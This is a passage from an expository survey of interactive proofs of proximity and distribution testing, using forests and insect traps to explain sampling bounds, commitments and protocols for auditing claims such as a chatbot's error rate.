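The prover must not be able to change the object once he knows where the verifier will look. If he learns her 55 trees the day before, he can cut out the diseased wood on those 55 and leave the other million infected. The estimate qδ then no longer holds, because it assumes the infection struck independently of her route. Couteau and colleagues therefore assume that the model under audit is fixed before anybody selects the test cases, and their framework does not cover an owner who alters it afterwards. They also mention reports of owners fitting their models to the biased data used in an evaluation, with results that did not generalize.

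One proposal is to derive the seeds for the test cases from a public value that nobody knows yet, such as the result of a future lottery, so that the prover cannot foresee the cases. Before the draw, the parties fix the model, the criteria and the rule for turning the result into seeds. A lottery works well because anyone able to rig the draw would normally have a more profitable use for that ability. However, the draw selects only the set of cases, and the prover can see the result. The verifier still needs private randomness to decide which of the prover's answers to check, and the prover must not learn which ones she chose before sending them all.

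## Checking a proportion by looking at a few cases

A verifier who can visit only a few trees can still check how many are infected, if she accepts a nearly correct count. Funda Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced proofs with this weaker guarantee in 2004. Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson studied them systematically in 2013 and named them interactive proofs of proximity. They wanted a way to delegate computations on data too large for the client to read.

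### What the verifier holds and what she can look up

The input in these proofs has two parts, which Chen and colleagues call the explicit input and the implicit input. The verifier holds the explicit input but can only query entries of the implicit input. For the forest, the explicit input is the claimed number k and the implicit input is the string w.

Goldreich (2026), in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, gives the definition. Let Π be the set of strings of length n that have the claimed property, and let ε be the share of wrong entries that the verifier can live with. She exchanges messages with the prover, queries some entries of the string x, and decides. Two conditions have to hold:

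- *Completeness*: if x is in Π, some prover gets her to accept with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness*: if x differs from every string in Π in more than εn places, she rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does.

If x is outside Π but within ε of it, she may do either. For a count, the distance is easy to work out. If j trees are infected and the prover claims k, |j − k| entries would have to change to make the claim true, so the distance is |j − k|/n.

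*Non-Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (Gur and Rothblum, 2013) describes one such proof that works for every property. The prover sends the whole string, and the verifier checks that it has the property and compares it with the real object at a few random places. In the forest, the prover sends 131,072 bytes, and the verifier confirms that the entries add up to k and visits 55 random trees. If the list is wrong for 2% of the trees, she finds an error with probability just over 2/3. If it is wrong for fewer than 2%, the true count is within about 21,000 of k. The prover who sent a million zeros for a dying forest now fails as soon as the verifier visits an infected tree.

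This protocol suits a forest, where sending a million bits is easy and walking to a tree is slow. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson wanted shorter messages, for data too large to send. They started from the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which ends in a claim about the extension's value at one random point. Their verifier cannot check that value, since it depends on every entry. But she only has to reject strings that are far from Π, and Goldreich explains how this helps. She runs many copies of the protocol at once, each ending at its own random point. If her string is far from Π and she runs enough copies, the string is very likely to be η-far from satisfying the final claims, meaning that no string within distance η of it satisfies them all. With more help from the prover, she can detect this with roughly 1/η queries.

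The number of copies grows as ηn, so fewer queries mean longer messages. Apart from slowly growing factors, the number of queries times the length of the messages is about n. This works for every property in the class NC, the problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size and very small depth. But for a list the size of a forest, the slowly growing factors matter. With η at 1/1024, the verifier would run some 20,000 copies, and their messages would be much longer than the list of all the trees.

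For some properties, a prover's help greatly reduces how much of the input the verifier has to read. Suppose the claim is that n numbers in a finite field are the values of a single polynomial of degree n/2. Any n/2 + 1 values fit some polynomial of that degree, so a verifier working alone has to read more than half of the numbers. With a prover, the verifier needs only about √n queries and messages of about that length.

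Several lower bounds limit any improvement. The verifier needs on the order of 1/ε queries for all but degenerate properties, for the same reason that she needed 1/(3δ) visits in the previous section. Yael Kalai and Ron Rothblum showed in 2015, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some property in NC the number of queries times the amount of communication must grow at least as fast as n. For some properties, if the verifier sends a single message of public coin tosses and the prover replies once, the number of queries plus the length of the reply must be at least about √n.

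### Unequal trees and random trees

The definition counts every entry equally, but an infected tree beside a footpath is more dangerous than one in a thicket. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* covers the case where errors are weighted by a distribution unknown to the verifier, such as how often people walk under each tree. The verifier may query any tree and also receives random draws from this distribution. For every property in NC and every τ up to √n, there is a proof with about τ + 1/ε queries, about as many draws, and messages of length about n/τ + 1/ε. Without a prover, researchers have found such tests for only a few properties.

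Goldberg and Rothblum show that a verifier who gets only random trees can also check any property in NC, using about √n samples and √n communication. She privately decides which places an ordinary proof would have her query, and draws the same number of random trees. She then renumbers the forest so that the trees she drew stand at those places, tells the prover the new numbering, and runs the ordinary proof on the renumbered forest. The numbering must not reveal which places she will check. A completely random numbering would hide them, but describing it would take more bits than the forest itself, so Goldberg and Rothblum use a set of hash functions with short descriptions.

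This method depends on private coin tosses. For the claim that two plots match tree by tree, Goldberg and Rothblum proved that if the coins are public and the verifier draws far fewer than √n samples, then the number of samples times the amount of communication must be at least proportional to n. A written proof alone hardly helps with this claim unless it is about as long as the string.

### A survey of 1,600 trees

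In most of these protocols the honest prover reads the whole string, which in the forest means examining a million trees. Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum (2025), in *Doubly Sub-Linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity*, asked for proofs in which the honest prover doesn't have to read the whole string either. The verifier should make far fewer queries than someone testing the property alone, and the honest prover should not make many more than that lone tester. Such proofs can exist only for properties that can be tested with few queries, because a lone tester could run both the prover and the verifier.

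An honest prover who has examined only some of the trees can only estimate the share, so the verifier has to tolerate small errors in his claim. Couteau and colleagues therefore use two limits. The verifier should accept with probability at least 2/3 if the claimed share is off by at most ε_c, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if it is off by more than ε_f. The amount of work required depends on the gap g = ε_f − ε_c.

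Suppose the prover claims that 20% of the trees are infected. The verifier will tolerate an error of one percentage point but wants to catch an error of more than six, so g is 0.05. A simple protocol goes as follows:

1. She picks 1,600 random trees and sends the prover their numbers.
2. He reports the condition of each one.
3. She rejects unless he reports between 280 and 360 infected trees, which is 17.5% to 22.5%.
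4. She visits 80 of the 1,600, chosen at random, and rejects if any of them differs from his report.

| | 21% really infected, honest prover | 26% really infected, lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| Infected trees among the 1,600, on average | 336 | 416 |
| Most he can report | 360 | 360 |
| False reports he needs, on average | 0 | 56 |
| Chance that she accepts | about 93% | about 9% |

The liar cannot influence which trees are in the sample. If about 416 trees are infected, he has to call at least 56 of them healthy to stay within the limit, before he knows which 80 trees she will visit. Each visit then has about a 3.5% chance of exposing him, so 80 visits will usually expose him.

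The two samples differ in size because the first is for estimating a share and the second is for finding a lie. At these infection rates, the infected share in a random sample of m trees typically differs from the share in the whole forest by about 0.4/√m, so the sample has to grow as 1/g² to keep this error small compared with g. Once the prover has reported on the sample, the verifier only has to find one lie among reports of which roughly a share g are false, and about 1/g visits are enough for that. With g at 0.05, 1/g² and 1/g give 400 reports and 20 visits, and the example uses four times as many of each to bring both error rates below 10%. Working alone, the verifier would need to visit nearly 600 trees for the same error rates.

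The prover can avoid sending the whole list by using a method from *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity*. He states only how many of the 1,600 trees are infected, and the verifier secretly picks one tree. He then says how many infected trees are in the first 800 and how many are in the last 800. She checks that the two numbers add up to his total and tells him which half contains her tree. He splits that half in the same way, and after about eleven steps his claim is about a single tree, which she visits. If his total is off by 56, the average error is 3.5% per tree. He can put all the error in one half, but her tree is equally likely to be in the other, so the expected error per tree stays at 3.5% at every step. For a single tree the error is either zero or one, so she catches him with a probability of at least 3.5%, as she would with the list.

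Like sum-check, this method reduces a claim about a sum to a claim about one value. It ends at a real tree, which she can examine, whereas sum-check ends at a point like (5,7), where there is no tree. But she has to repeat it many times, because a single run catches a lie only as often as visiting one random tree would.

Amir and colleagues gave a protocol for counts in which the verifier needed only about 1/ε looks, but the prover's work grew as 1/ε³. They asked whether 1/ε² was possible, and Couteau and colleagues showed that it was. In their protocol, the prover examines one sample at the start, and the rest of the conversation concerns only that sample. They point out that the list protocol already achieves the same numbers of looks. Their version mainly shortens the messages.

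The same spot check works for claims that are not about proportions. Suppose every tree has a numbered tag, and the prover claims that no two tags are the same. In a protocol by Amir and colleagues, the verifier names some random trees, the prover reports their tags, and she then visits a few of them. Suppose every number is actually on two trees, and she names 4,096 trees and visits 256 of them. About eight pairs in the sample share a tag, and the prover has to misreport at least one tree in each pair to hide this. Her visits catch a misreported tag about 40% of the time. If she worked alone and visited 256 random trees, she would find a matching pair only 3% of the time.

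### Why neither party can do less

Couteau and colleagues proved that both sample sizes are the best possible up to constant factors. The verifier needs on the order of 1/g visits to catch a cheat who hides the infection of a further fraction 1.5g of the trees, by the argument in the previous section. The two parties together need on the order of 1/g² looks because one person could simulate their whole conversation and so distinguish an infection rate of 50% from one of 50% + 1.5g. That takes about 1/g² looks however she chooses the trees.

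They also showed that such a protocol must sometimes reject an honest prover. Suppose the claim is that half the trees are infected, and both parties look at only a small part of the forest. Every tree they see might be healthy, even though the claim is true. A verifier who never rejects a true claim has to accept in that case, so she also accepts when the whole forest is healthy. To be certain of success, an honest prover has to examine a fixed share of the forest, however large the forest is.

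### Cases drawn from the wild

The trees in the forest are on a numbered list, and each tree counts once. Often there is no such list. Suppose a company claims that 20% of the conversations people have with its chatbot contain a mistake. The verifier can collect conversations as they occur, but she can't ask for conversation number 300,000, and nobody knows the distribution the conversations come from.

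Couteau and colleagues count the cases drawn separately from the cases judged. The verifier draws about 1/g² conversations and sends them to the company, which judges them all. She judges about 1/g of them herself. This saves her a lot if drawing a case means copying a log and judging it means paying an expert to read it, but very little if most of the expense is in collecting the cases.

No protocol can reduce the number of draws below the order of 1/g² in a case like this, no matter how many questions the verifier asks or how much the prover knows. Suppose every conversation arrives already correctly marked as good or bad, so the only unknown is how often the bad ones arrive. The prover can't help with that, because a liar can say whatever an honest prover would say if the claim were true. The verifier has to estimate the rate from the marks alone, as one estimates a coin's bias by tossing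 it. In the forest, by contrast, the string fixes the proportion, and the verifier can check any entry the prover reports.

The theorem shows that halving g makes the verifier draw four times as many cases, but its constants are little help in estimating how many draws a particular audit needs. For the numbers in the forest example and error rates of one in three, the lower bound is only four draws, while the protocol's proof requires about 8,000.

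The bound also does not apply when the claimed share is at or very near 0 or 1. To check that *no* conversation contains a mistake, the verifier can draw a few and reject the claim if she finds a mistake in any of them. If more than 5% of conversations contain mistakes, she will find one with probability at least 2/3 by drawing 22. She draws and judges all 22 herself, so the prover doesn't help.

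### Cases made by a program

The verifier needs fewer draws if a program generates the cases and both parties can run it on seeds of their choice. The share in question is then exactly the average verdict over all possible seeds, so the seeds are like the trees in a numbered forest. The verifier can name 1/g² seeds with a short formula, and she needs to run the program and judge the result for only about 1/g of them.

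The prover's work can also serve many audits. Once a public draw has fixed the seeds, the company judges the resulting cases once, and each auditor checks about 1/g of them. The same cases can support several claims if everybody fixes the criteria before the draw. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of criteria. If the chance that the set is misleading on any criterion is kept at 5%, going from one criterion to a hundred makes the set a little more than twice as large.

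Many standard measures reduce to a few proportions. A model's accuracy is one proportion. Comparing a model's approval rates for two groups of applicants takes four, because each rate is one proportion divided by another. Even an average of ratings between 0 and 1 can become a proportion if we draw a random threshold for each case and record whether the rating reaches it.

Checking a proportion within a small group takes more cases. If pines make up 5% of a simulated forest, then a gap of five percentage points in the infection rate among pines is a gap of 0.25 points in the share of all trees that are infected pines. The bare formulas then give 400 visits instead of 20, and 160,000 reports instead of 400. A program that can generate pines without generating the other trees avoids this increase.

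The verifier needs fewer draws because she now learns how the chatbot does on invented conversations. To say anything about real ones, she needs a bound on how far the two can differ. No prover can convince her, with far fewer than 1/g² real draws, that mistakes are about as common in real conversations as in the invented ones. If one could, she could combine this with the audit of the program, which takes few draws, and verify the real rate. That would contradict the lower bound for cases from the wild. So she has to make the draws she avoided in the audit when she checks the program against real conversations, unless she trusts someone who has already done that work. Couteau and colleagues present the choice as a trade-off and do not recommend synthetic data in general.

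### When the two parties measure differently

So far, a single mismatch has been enough to reject the prover's claim. But two competent foresters will sometimes disagree about the same tree, and two people judging whether a chatbot's answer was harmful will disagree more often. Rejecting at the first mismatch would then mean rejecting honest provers.

Couteau and colleagues give each party its own scoring function, with scores from 0 to 1. The scores may differ by any amount on a share ρ of the cases, and by at most γ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most

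κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

If the only scores are infected and healthy, γ is zero and κ is the share of trees on which the two foresters may disagree. The claim is about the share of trees that *the prover* diagnoses as infected, and the verifier cannot query the prover's diagnoses.

Suppose again that the claim is 20%, with ε_c at 1%, ε_f at 6% and κ at 1%. If the claim is acceptable, the prover's foresters would find at most 21% infected, so the verifier's would find at most 22%. If the claim is badly wrong because it is too low, the prover's foresters would find more than 26%, and the verifier's might find just over 25%. The gap between the two cases shrinks from five points to three, because disagreement between the foresters can raise the verifier's figure in the first case and lower it in the second. In general, the usable gap is g − 2κ.

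To allow for honest disagreement, the verifier counts mismatches over many visits. Using the method of repeated splitting, she should find a mismatch on at most about κ of her visits if the prover is honest and on at least about g − κ if his claim is false. She accepts if the share is at most g/2, which lies halfway between. The prover's reports now grow as 1/(g − 2κ)² and her visits as g/(g − 2κ)². For g = 0.05, leaving out constants, this gives:

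| Average disagreement κ | Usable gap | Verifier's visits | Prover's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.005 | 0.04 | 31 | 625 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 56 | 1,111 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 0.025 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

A 1% disagreement nearly triples the work on both sides, and a 2% disagreement multiplies it by 25. The constants are also large. For κ = 0.01 and an error rate of one in three, the proof uses about 4,800 visits, while by a similarly cautious calculation about 4,000 would be enough for a verifier who ignored the prover and surveyed random trees. With these constants, the prover's help reduces the verifier's visits only when g is below about 4%, and the reduction grows as g shrinks.

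Other protocols lose this guarantee too. Suppose her foresters would find 20% of the trees infected, and his may disagree with hers on up to 3% of the trees. His could then find as few as 17% infected or as many as 23%. A prover whose foresters find 17% can send the same messages as one whose foresters find 23%, and nothing she can observe distinguishes the two. If the claim is 23% and she wants to catch errors of five points, no number of visits will help. For yes-or-no judgments, Couteau and colleagues proved that every protocol fails once 2κ exceeds g. For finer scores, there is a small gap between the cases their protocol handles and the cases they proved impossible, and they leave that gap open.

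Finer scores also allow a test that needs fewer judgments from the verifier. Suppose two judges rate answers from 0 to 1 and always agree to within 0.1, but rarely agree exactly. The basic protocol counts a difference of 0.1 as a mismatch one time in ten, so even an honest prover keeps producing mismatches. A variant ignores all differences up to γ. With ρ = 0, γ = 0.1 and a usable gap of 0.01, the variant needs about a twentieth as many judgments as the basic protocol, ignoring constant factors.

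Both versions assume the bound on disagreement, κ, without checking it. A prover has reason to argue for a large κ, because a larger κ allows more mismatches. The verifier therefore needs her own evidence about how often competent foresters disagree, for example from trials in which both teams examine the same trees without knowing each other's results. Both teams must also fix their ways of measuring in advance. The bound would mean nothing if the prover's foresters could settle on a diagnosis after learning which tree the verifier was about to visit.

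Disagreement may also be random, as when an instrument misreads some trees at a known rate and repeats the error whenever it measures the same tree again. Couteau and colleagues describe a study from the same month, by Noga Amit, Guy Rothblum and Shafi Goldwasser, in which the prover and the verifier each see the input through separate noise of this kind. If the honest prover sees the data without noise and the noise rate is known, proofs of proximity still exist for every property in NC. In the study's other cases, some fairly simple properties have no such proof, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

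## Checking claims about a distribution from random samples

Many claims concern a whole distribution rather than a single proportion, such as how many insect species live in a forest or how evenly the insects are divided among species. Suppose a catalogue lists N = 1,000,000 species of insect, and the verifier has a trap. Each insect she catches is an independent random draw from the forest's distribution D, in which species x has probability D(x). She can't look up D(x) or choose which species she catches. The prover has trapped insects there for years and claims to know all of D.

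The usual measure of how far apart two distributions P and Q are is again the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It equals half the sum of the differences for the single species:

d(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all species x.

If three species have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% in one forest and 40%, 30% and 30% in another, the distance d is ½ · (10% + 0 + 10%) = 10%. The distance also measures how well an expert can tell the forests apart from one random insect. If a fair coin decides which forest the insect comes from, the expert's best guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2, which is 55% here.

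### Proofs about a distribution

*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2018) extended proofs of proximity from strings to distributions. A property Π is now a set of distributions, such as all those in which at most half a million species occur. The prover knows the distribution D, while the verifier has only her random draws from it. Completeness and soundness have the same definitions as for strings, except that ε is now a total variation distance. The main quantities to minimize are the number of draws and the length of the messages.

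A verifier can check the prover's copy of a string at about 1/ε random places, but a copy of a distribution is harder to check. If the prover sends a table Q of probabilities for a million insect species, trapping one insect gives her almost no evidence about whether the probability listed for its species is right. She can still use the table by first checking, without drawing samples, that Q has the claimed property, and then testing whether her samples fit Q. For a table of N probabilities, the test takes on the order of √N/ε² samples. Chiesa and Gur showed that this method works for every property.

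Some claims need far fewer draws. To show that at most 500,000 of the species live in the forest, the prover lists 500,000 species, and the verifier checks that every insect she catches is on the list. If the claim is wrong by more than ε = 10%, any such list misses more than 10% of the insects, so in 22 draws she has a 90% chance of catching one that isn't listed. Without the list, she would need on the order of N/log N draws, or about 72,000 if constants are ignored.

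### Why uniformity takes about √N draws

Now suppose the prover claims that all million species are equally common. The verifier must be able to distinguish a forest where this is true from one where a random half of the species are missing and the rest are equally common. The two distributions are far apart, at distance 1/2. But she doesn't know which half is missing, so she can distinguish the forests only by looking for repeats, meaning pairs of insects of the same species.

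| Insects caught | Expected repeats, all species equally common | Expected repeats, half the species missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 4.5 | 9 |

With 100 insects, she will almost certainly see no repeat in either forest. With 3,000, she can decide by checking whether there are more than six repeats, but she will be wrong about one time in five. In general, testing uniformity without a prover takes on the order of √N/ε² draws.

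Chiesa and Gur proved that a prover cannot reduce this number of draws. Suppose some protocol verifies uniformity with s draws. If the claim is true, D must give every species probability 1/N, so the verifier can work out how an honest prover would answer any question. She can therefore run the protocol without the prover, supplying the answers herself and still using s draws.

If D is uniform, this conversation has the same probabilities as the real one, so she accepts with probability at least 2/3. If D is far from uniform, a cheating prover could have used the same strategy as her imitation of the honest prover, so soundness requires her to reject with probability at least 2/3. Playing the prover may take her a long time, but it uses no extra insects, so she has tested uniformity alone with s draws. Therefore s must be at least on the order of √N/ε².

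The same argument applies to any claim that D equals one fully specified distribution, but not to the claim about 500,000 species, because many distributions satisfy that claim and the verifier could not have written the honest prover's list herself.

### Keeping the draws secret

A verifier can sometimes save far more draws by questioning the prover about them without revealing exactly what they were. Suppose he claims that no two species with consecutive catalogue numbers both live in the forest. She catches an insect, say species 4,127, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send him that number or the next one, 4,128. He must then say which species she caught. If his claim is true, only one of the two possible answers lives in the forest, so he knows which is right. If both do, he may have to guess. This protocol, by Chiesa and Gur, works with about 1/ε draws, whereas a verifier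 working alone needs about √N.

The coin toss has to be private because in a public-coin proof, where the verifier sends only random bits, the prover learns nothing about the verifier's draws and cannot help interpret them. Chiesa and Gur proved that in any such proof, the number of draws times the length of the messages must be at least about the number of draws the verifier would need without a prover. When the input is a string instead of a distribution, public and private coins are almost equally powerful.

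Public-coin proofs are still useful, partly because cryptographers know how to turn them into proofs that need no interaction. In *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties*, Herman (2024) constructed such proofs for claims whose truth doesn't depend on what the species are called. They use about N^(2/3) draws for N species, or 10,000 for a million species. Whether fewer draws would be enough is an open question.

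### The protocols of Herman and Rothblum

The table of a million probabilities is long to send and slow to check. Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum looked for protocols with short messages that still needed only about √N draws.

Herman and Rothblum began with label-invariant properties, which do not depend on the species' names. Examples are the number of species, the entropy of D (a measure of how evenly the insects are spread over the species) and D's distance from uniform. To check a claim about such a property, the verifier needs to know only how many species there are at each level of abundance. In *Verifying The Unseen* (2022), Herman and Rothblum showed that she can check these claims approximately with two messages, using about √N draws and √N communication. Estimating the three quantities without a prover takes on the order of N/log N draws.

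In the 2022 protocol, an honest prover needed more than polynomial time to construct the proof. The protocol in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (2023) reduced this to nearly linear time, and the verifier needed the same resources as before.

Many claims do depend on which species is which. For example, the prover might claim that abundance rises to a single peak and then falls across a catalogue ordered by species size. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) covers every property that a circuit of small depth can decide from a table of the probabilities. The parties represent D as a long string in which more common species take up more places. The verifier asks the prover for the string's values at many places, including some she can work out from her own draws, and the prover can't tell which those are. A cheating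 prover has to lie about so many places that he will probably lie about some she can check. The protocol needs no cryptography, but it takes about N^(18/19) draws, or 480,000 for a million species.

### Turning a distribution into a shared input

To cover more properties with fewer draws, Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, went back to the table of probabilities and had the prover commit to it instead of sending it. The protocol has three stages:

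1. *Commit.* The verifier chooses a hash function. The prover builds a tree with one leaf for each species, labelled with the probability Q(x) he gives it. Every node above the leaves carries the sum of the two probabilities below it and a hash of the two labels. He sends her the label at the top, where the probability must be 1.
2. *Test.* The verifier catches on the order of √N/ε² insects and names their species. For each one, the prover opens the probability in his table by revealing the labels along the path to its leaf. She runs a statistical test of whether her draws fit these probabilities, and rejects if they do not.
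3. *Prove.* The parties now treat the table as a string in which each species appears as often as its probability requires. The prover convinces her that a program for deciding the property would accept this string. She only has to look up about 1/ε places in it, which he opens from the same tree.

If the prover didn't commit to the whole table, he could choose each probability after hearing the verifier's earlier questions, or give probabilities that add up to more than 1. With the sums in the tree, every answer he can open must come from one valid distribution.

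For example, a forest might have four species with claimed probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The two nodes above the leaves carry 0.7 and 0.3, and the top carries 1. The string, with one symbol for each tenth of probability, is 1111222334. The test needs a random draw from Q itself. To get one, the verifier picks a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.55, and asks for the first species at which the running total reaches it. The running totals are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so the answer is species 2.

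Suppose D is far from having the property. If the prover commits to a table that is far from D, the test in the second stage will probably expose him. If his table is close to D, the table must be far from having the property, and the third stage will probably expose him. The verifier needs the sampled insects only in the second stage. After that, the claim is about a string the prover has committed to, and the verifier can look up any part of it. The two parties again share an input, though it may differ slightly from the actual distribution in the forest.

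The guarantee is only computational, because both the commitment and the proof in the third stage depend on the hash function. Herman and Rothblum point out that the lower bound of about √N draws still applies. The cryptography shortens the messages but does not reduce the minimum number of insects that must be sampled.

The following table gives rough figures for a million species. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the effect of the required accuracy.

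| Protocol | Claims covered | Verifier's draws | Numbers exchanged | Provers it is sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prover | Number of species, entropy | 72,000 | None | – |
| Full table (2018) | All | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | All |
| Label-invariant (2022, 2023) | Those that ignore names | 1,000 | 1,000 | All |
| Hidden queries (2024) | Those a shallow circuit can decide | 480,000 | 700,000 | All |
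| Committed table (2025) | Those a program can decide in polynomial time | 1,000 | 1,000 | Those with limited computing power |

The omitted factors matter for a million species. With ε at 10%, √N/ε² is 100,000, while √N alone is 1,000. If each opening takes 800 bytes (twenty labels of 40 bytes each), 100,000 separate openings take 80 megabytes, while the full table takes about 8 megabytes. The prover might as well send the table, which also makes the guarantee unconditional. The commitment saves communication only when there are many more species.

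The honest prover also needs many samples, on the order of N in the 2025 protocol. For claims that are hard to test, the prover can't avoid drawing a large sample, because otherwise a lone tester could play both prover and verifier and test the claim with few samples.

### Proving that a distribution is not uniform

The lower bound for uniformity depends on which of the two cases the prover is trying to establish. Canonne and colleagues first showed in 2025 that if he claims that D is *far* from uniform, the verifier needs only a constant number of draws, however many species there are. The basic protocol is short:

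1. The verifier tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she catches an insect in the forest. If it lands tails, she picks a species at random from the catalogue.
2. She tells the prover the species but not the result of the toss.
3. He guesses whether it came from the forest or from the catalogue.
4. She accepts if he is right.

The honest prover says "forest" whenever D(x) is at least 1/N, meaning the species is at least as common in the forest as in the catalogue. If d is the distance of D from uniform, he is right with probability (1 + d)/2, and no other strategy does better. If the forest is uniform, d is 0, so a cheating prover is right half the time, however much he knows.

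In the forest with half its species missing, the honest prover correctly identifies the source of every insect drawn from the forest and of half the species drawn from the catalogue, so he is right three times in four. If the verifier repeats the exchange 40 times and accepts when he is right at least 25 times, she accepts an honest prover about 97% of the time. If all the species are equally common, she accepts about 8% of the time. She needs about 20 insects from the forest, and would need no more if the catalogue listed a trillion species. When the claim was that the forest *is* uniform, she needed about 3,000 insects to distinguish the same two forests.

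Without a prover, testing whether a distribution is uniform is as hard as testing whether it is not, because reversing the verdict turns one test into the other. A prover breaks this symmetry because he helps only when his claim is true. If he claims that the distribution is uniform, the verifier already knows what an honest prover would say, so he can't tell her anything useful. If he claims that it is not uniform, he could be describing any of many distributions, and she can't imitate him without knowing which one is right. The protocol therefore asks him to show that he can tell samples of the unknown distribution from uniform samples. Passing supports his claim because he can't fake this ability. The same test can't establish uniformity, because a prover who has the ability could pretend to lack it.

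The protocol can also be made to reveal almost nothing else. If the parties repeat the basic exchange, the prover's answers gradually show the verifier which species are more common than average. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by having the verifier first combine several draws into one so that the two distributions barely overlap. An honest prover then almost always guesses right, so his answers give her only the results of her own coin tosses. They prove this for a verifier who follows the protocol, and leave open whether it holds for one who does not.

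The method extends well beyond uniformity. To show that an insect's species depends on where it was caught, the prover can distinguish real pairs of species and place from pairs the verifier made by combining one insect's species with another's place. Each exchange needs two draws. The verifier can also check that D is far from a whole class of distributions, if the class is simple enough to learn from few draws. She fits a distribution from the class to her draws, and the prover shows that he can tell draws from D apart from draws from the fitted distribution.

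In another version, two sellers each know only their own dataset and want to convince a buyer that the datasets differ. The buyer tosses a coin to choose a dataset, draws a record from it, and asks the first seller how common that record is in his data. She then passes his answer to the second seller, who guesses which dataset the record came from. If the datasets have the same distribution, the sellers can do no better than chance.

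Canonne and colleagues argue that this is the kind of claim a buyer of data cares about, since nobody pays for uniform noise. But the claim is weak, because a dataset of one worthless record copied a million times is as far from uniform as a dataset can be. The verifier learns that the data have some structure, but not whether it is the structure she wants. If she wants to know that the data match a particular known distribution, the old lower bound applies.

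### Comparing two species at a time

The √N bound applies to plain random draws, so another way around it is to give the verifier a more powerful kind of query. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) also lets her name two species and receive a random draw restricted to those two. In the forest, this would be a trap with bait that attracts only those two species, and attracts both equally. By repeating the query, she can estimate how much more common one is than the other.

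With this access and a prover, she can verify any label-invariant property, and the number of draws and comparisons she needs grows only as a power of log N. The messages are still about √N long. Without a prover, some of these properties need at least on the order of N^(1/3) comparisons, so neither the trap nor the prover is enough alone.

A prover can still cheat if the verifier only compares the probabilities of species. Suppose 1,000 equally common species live in the forest, and the prover claims there are 100,000. Every comparison between two trapped insects shows that their species are equally common, which fits both numbers. The verifier can check the ratios between probabilities, but these stay the same if the prover multiplies every probability by the same factor. To stop him, she needs the true probability of at least one species, and for equally common species this amounts to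 knowing how many there are.

Biswas and colleagues have the verifier check the number with random species from the catalogue. Suppose the prover claims the forest has 100,000 species. She picks thirty species from the catalogue and asks him to name one that lives there. If his claim is true, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the thirty lives in the forest. If the forest has only 1,000 species, the chance is 3%. She can check any species he names with the baited trap.

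If he claims instead that there are only 1,000 species, she mixes the species of one trapped insect with thirty from the catalogue and asks him which one she caught. If the claim is true, he can nearly always tell, because the other thirty are probably absent from the forest. If there are really 100,000 species, about three of the thirty live there too, and he picks the right one less than a third of the time.

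The saving appears only for very large N. With a million species, log₂ N is about 20 and its cube is about 8,000, while √N is 1,000. Someone would also have to build the trap. For records in a database, the owner could easily answer such a query, but the verifier would then have to trust the owner to answer truthfully.

### Where the verifier's samples come from

A forester can set her own trap, but a buyer of data can usually get the roughly √N records she needs only from the seller. If he supplies them to every potential customer, he gives his product away. For example, if the dataset has a million records and each potential buyer receives a random thousand, 693 buyers who pool their records will have about half the dataset.

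Canonne and colleagues, who raise this objection, suggest that the problem is manageable when the verifier needs only a few records, because a "secure, preliminary commitment on the prover's side" could then supply them. For example, the seller could hash all his records into a tree and send the top label. The two parties would then choose some positions at random, using a method neither controls, and he would open the records at those positions. He can't pick flattering records, because he committed to the dataset before he knew the positions.

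If the seller chose the records himself, they would prove nothing, because he could draw them from an invented distribution for which his claim is true. With the commitment, the buyer's draws are random, but they come from the committed records, and the protocol proves the claim only for those records. This may be enough for a sale, since she can require him to deliver the same records. She might not even need random draws, because he could give her an ordinary argument that the committed records have the property, as he could for any committed string. But if he says that the records describe the insects in a forest, neither method shows that he caught any. To check that the records describe the forest, she needs some draws that he did not supply.

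The commitment also causes a problem for the coin-tossing protocol. If the seller opens a record for the buyer, he knows which one she has. When she later sends him either that record or a random entry from the catalogue, he can guess which of the two she sent almost every time, even if his data are uniform. She must therefore receive her draws without the seller learning which records they are. A cryptographic technique called oblivious transfer lets a receiver take one item from a list without the sender learning which, but using it would make the guarantee computational.

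Other protocols can still work if the prover sees the draws late enough. In Herman and Rothblum's 2025 protocol, the verifier tells him every species she has caught, but only after he has committed to his table. The order matters just as much when the claim is that at most 500,000 species live in the forest. If he learned her 22 draws before writing his list, he could include those species and fill the remaining places with anything.

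The verifier's samples may be confidential, as patient records are. In *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) consider a verifier who trusts the prover neither to make true claims nor to see her data. They require that changing any one of her s samples hardly affects the probability of any conversation. If the probability may change by at most a factor of about 1 + 1/√s, which is roughly 3% for a thousand samples, they show that any private-coin protocol with one message each way can be replaced by a public-coin one that uses about the same number of samples. When the privacy requirement is very loose, private coins do reduce the number of samples. The protocols that need very few samples work by showing the prover a disguised sample and asking what he can tell about it. Under the stricter requirement, the verifier cannot reveal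 enough for him to recognise it.

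## PAC verification of a learned predictor

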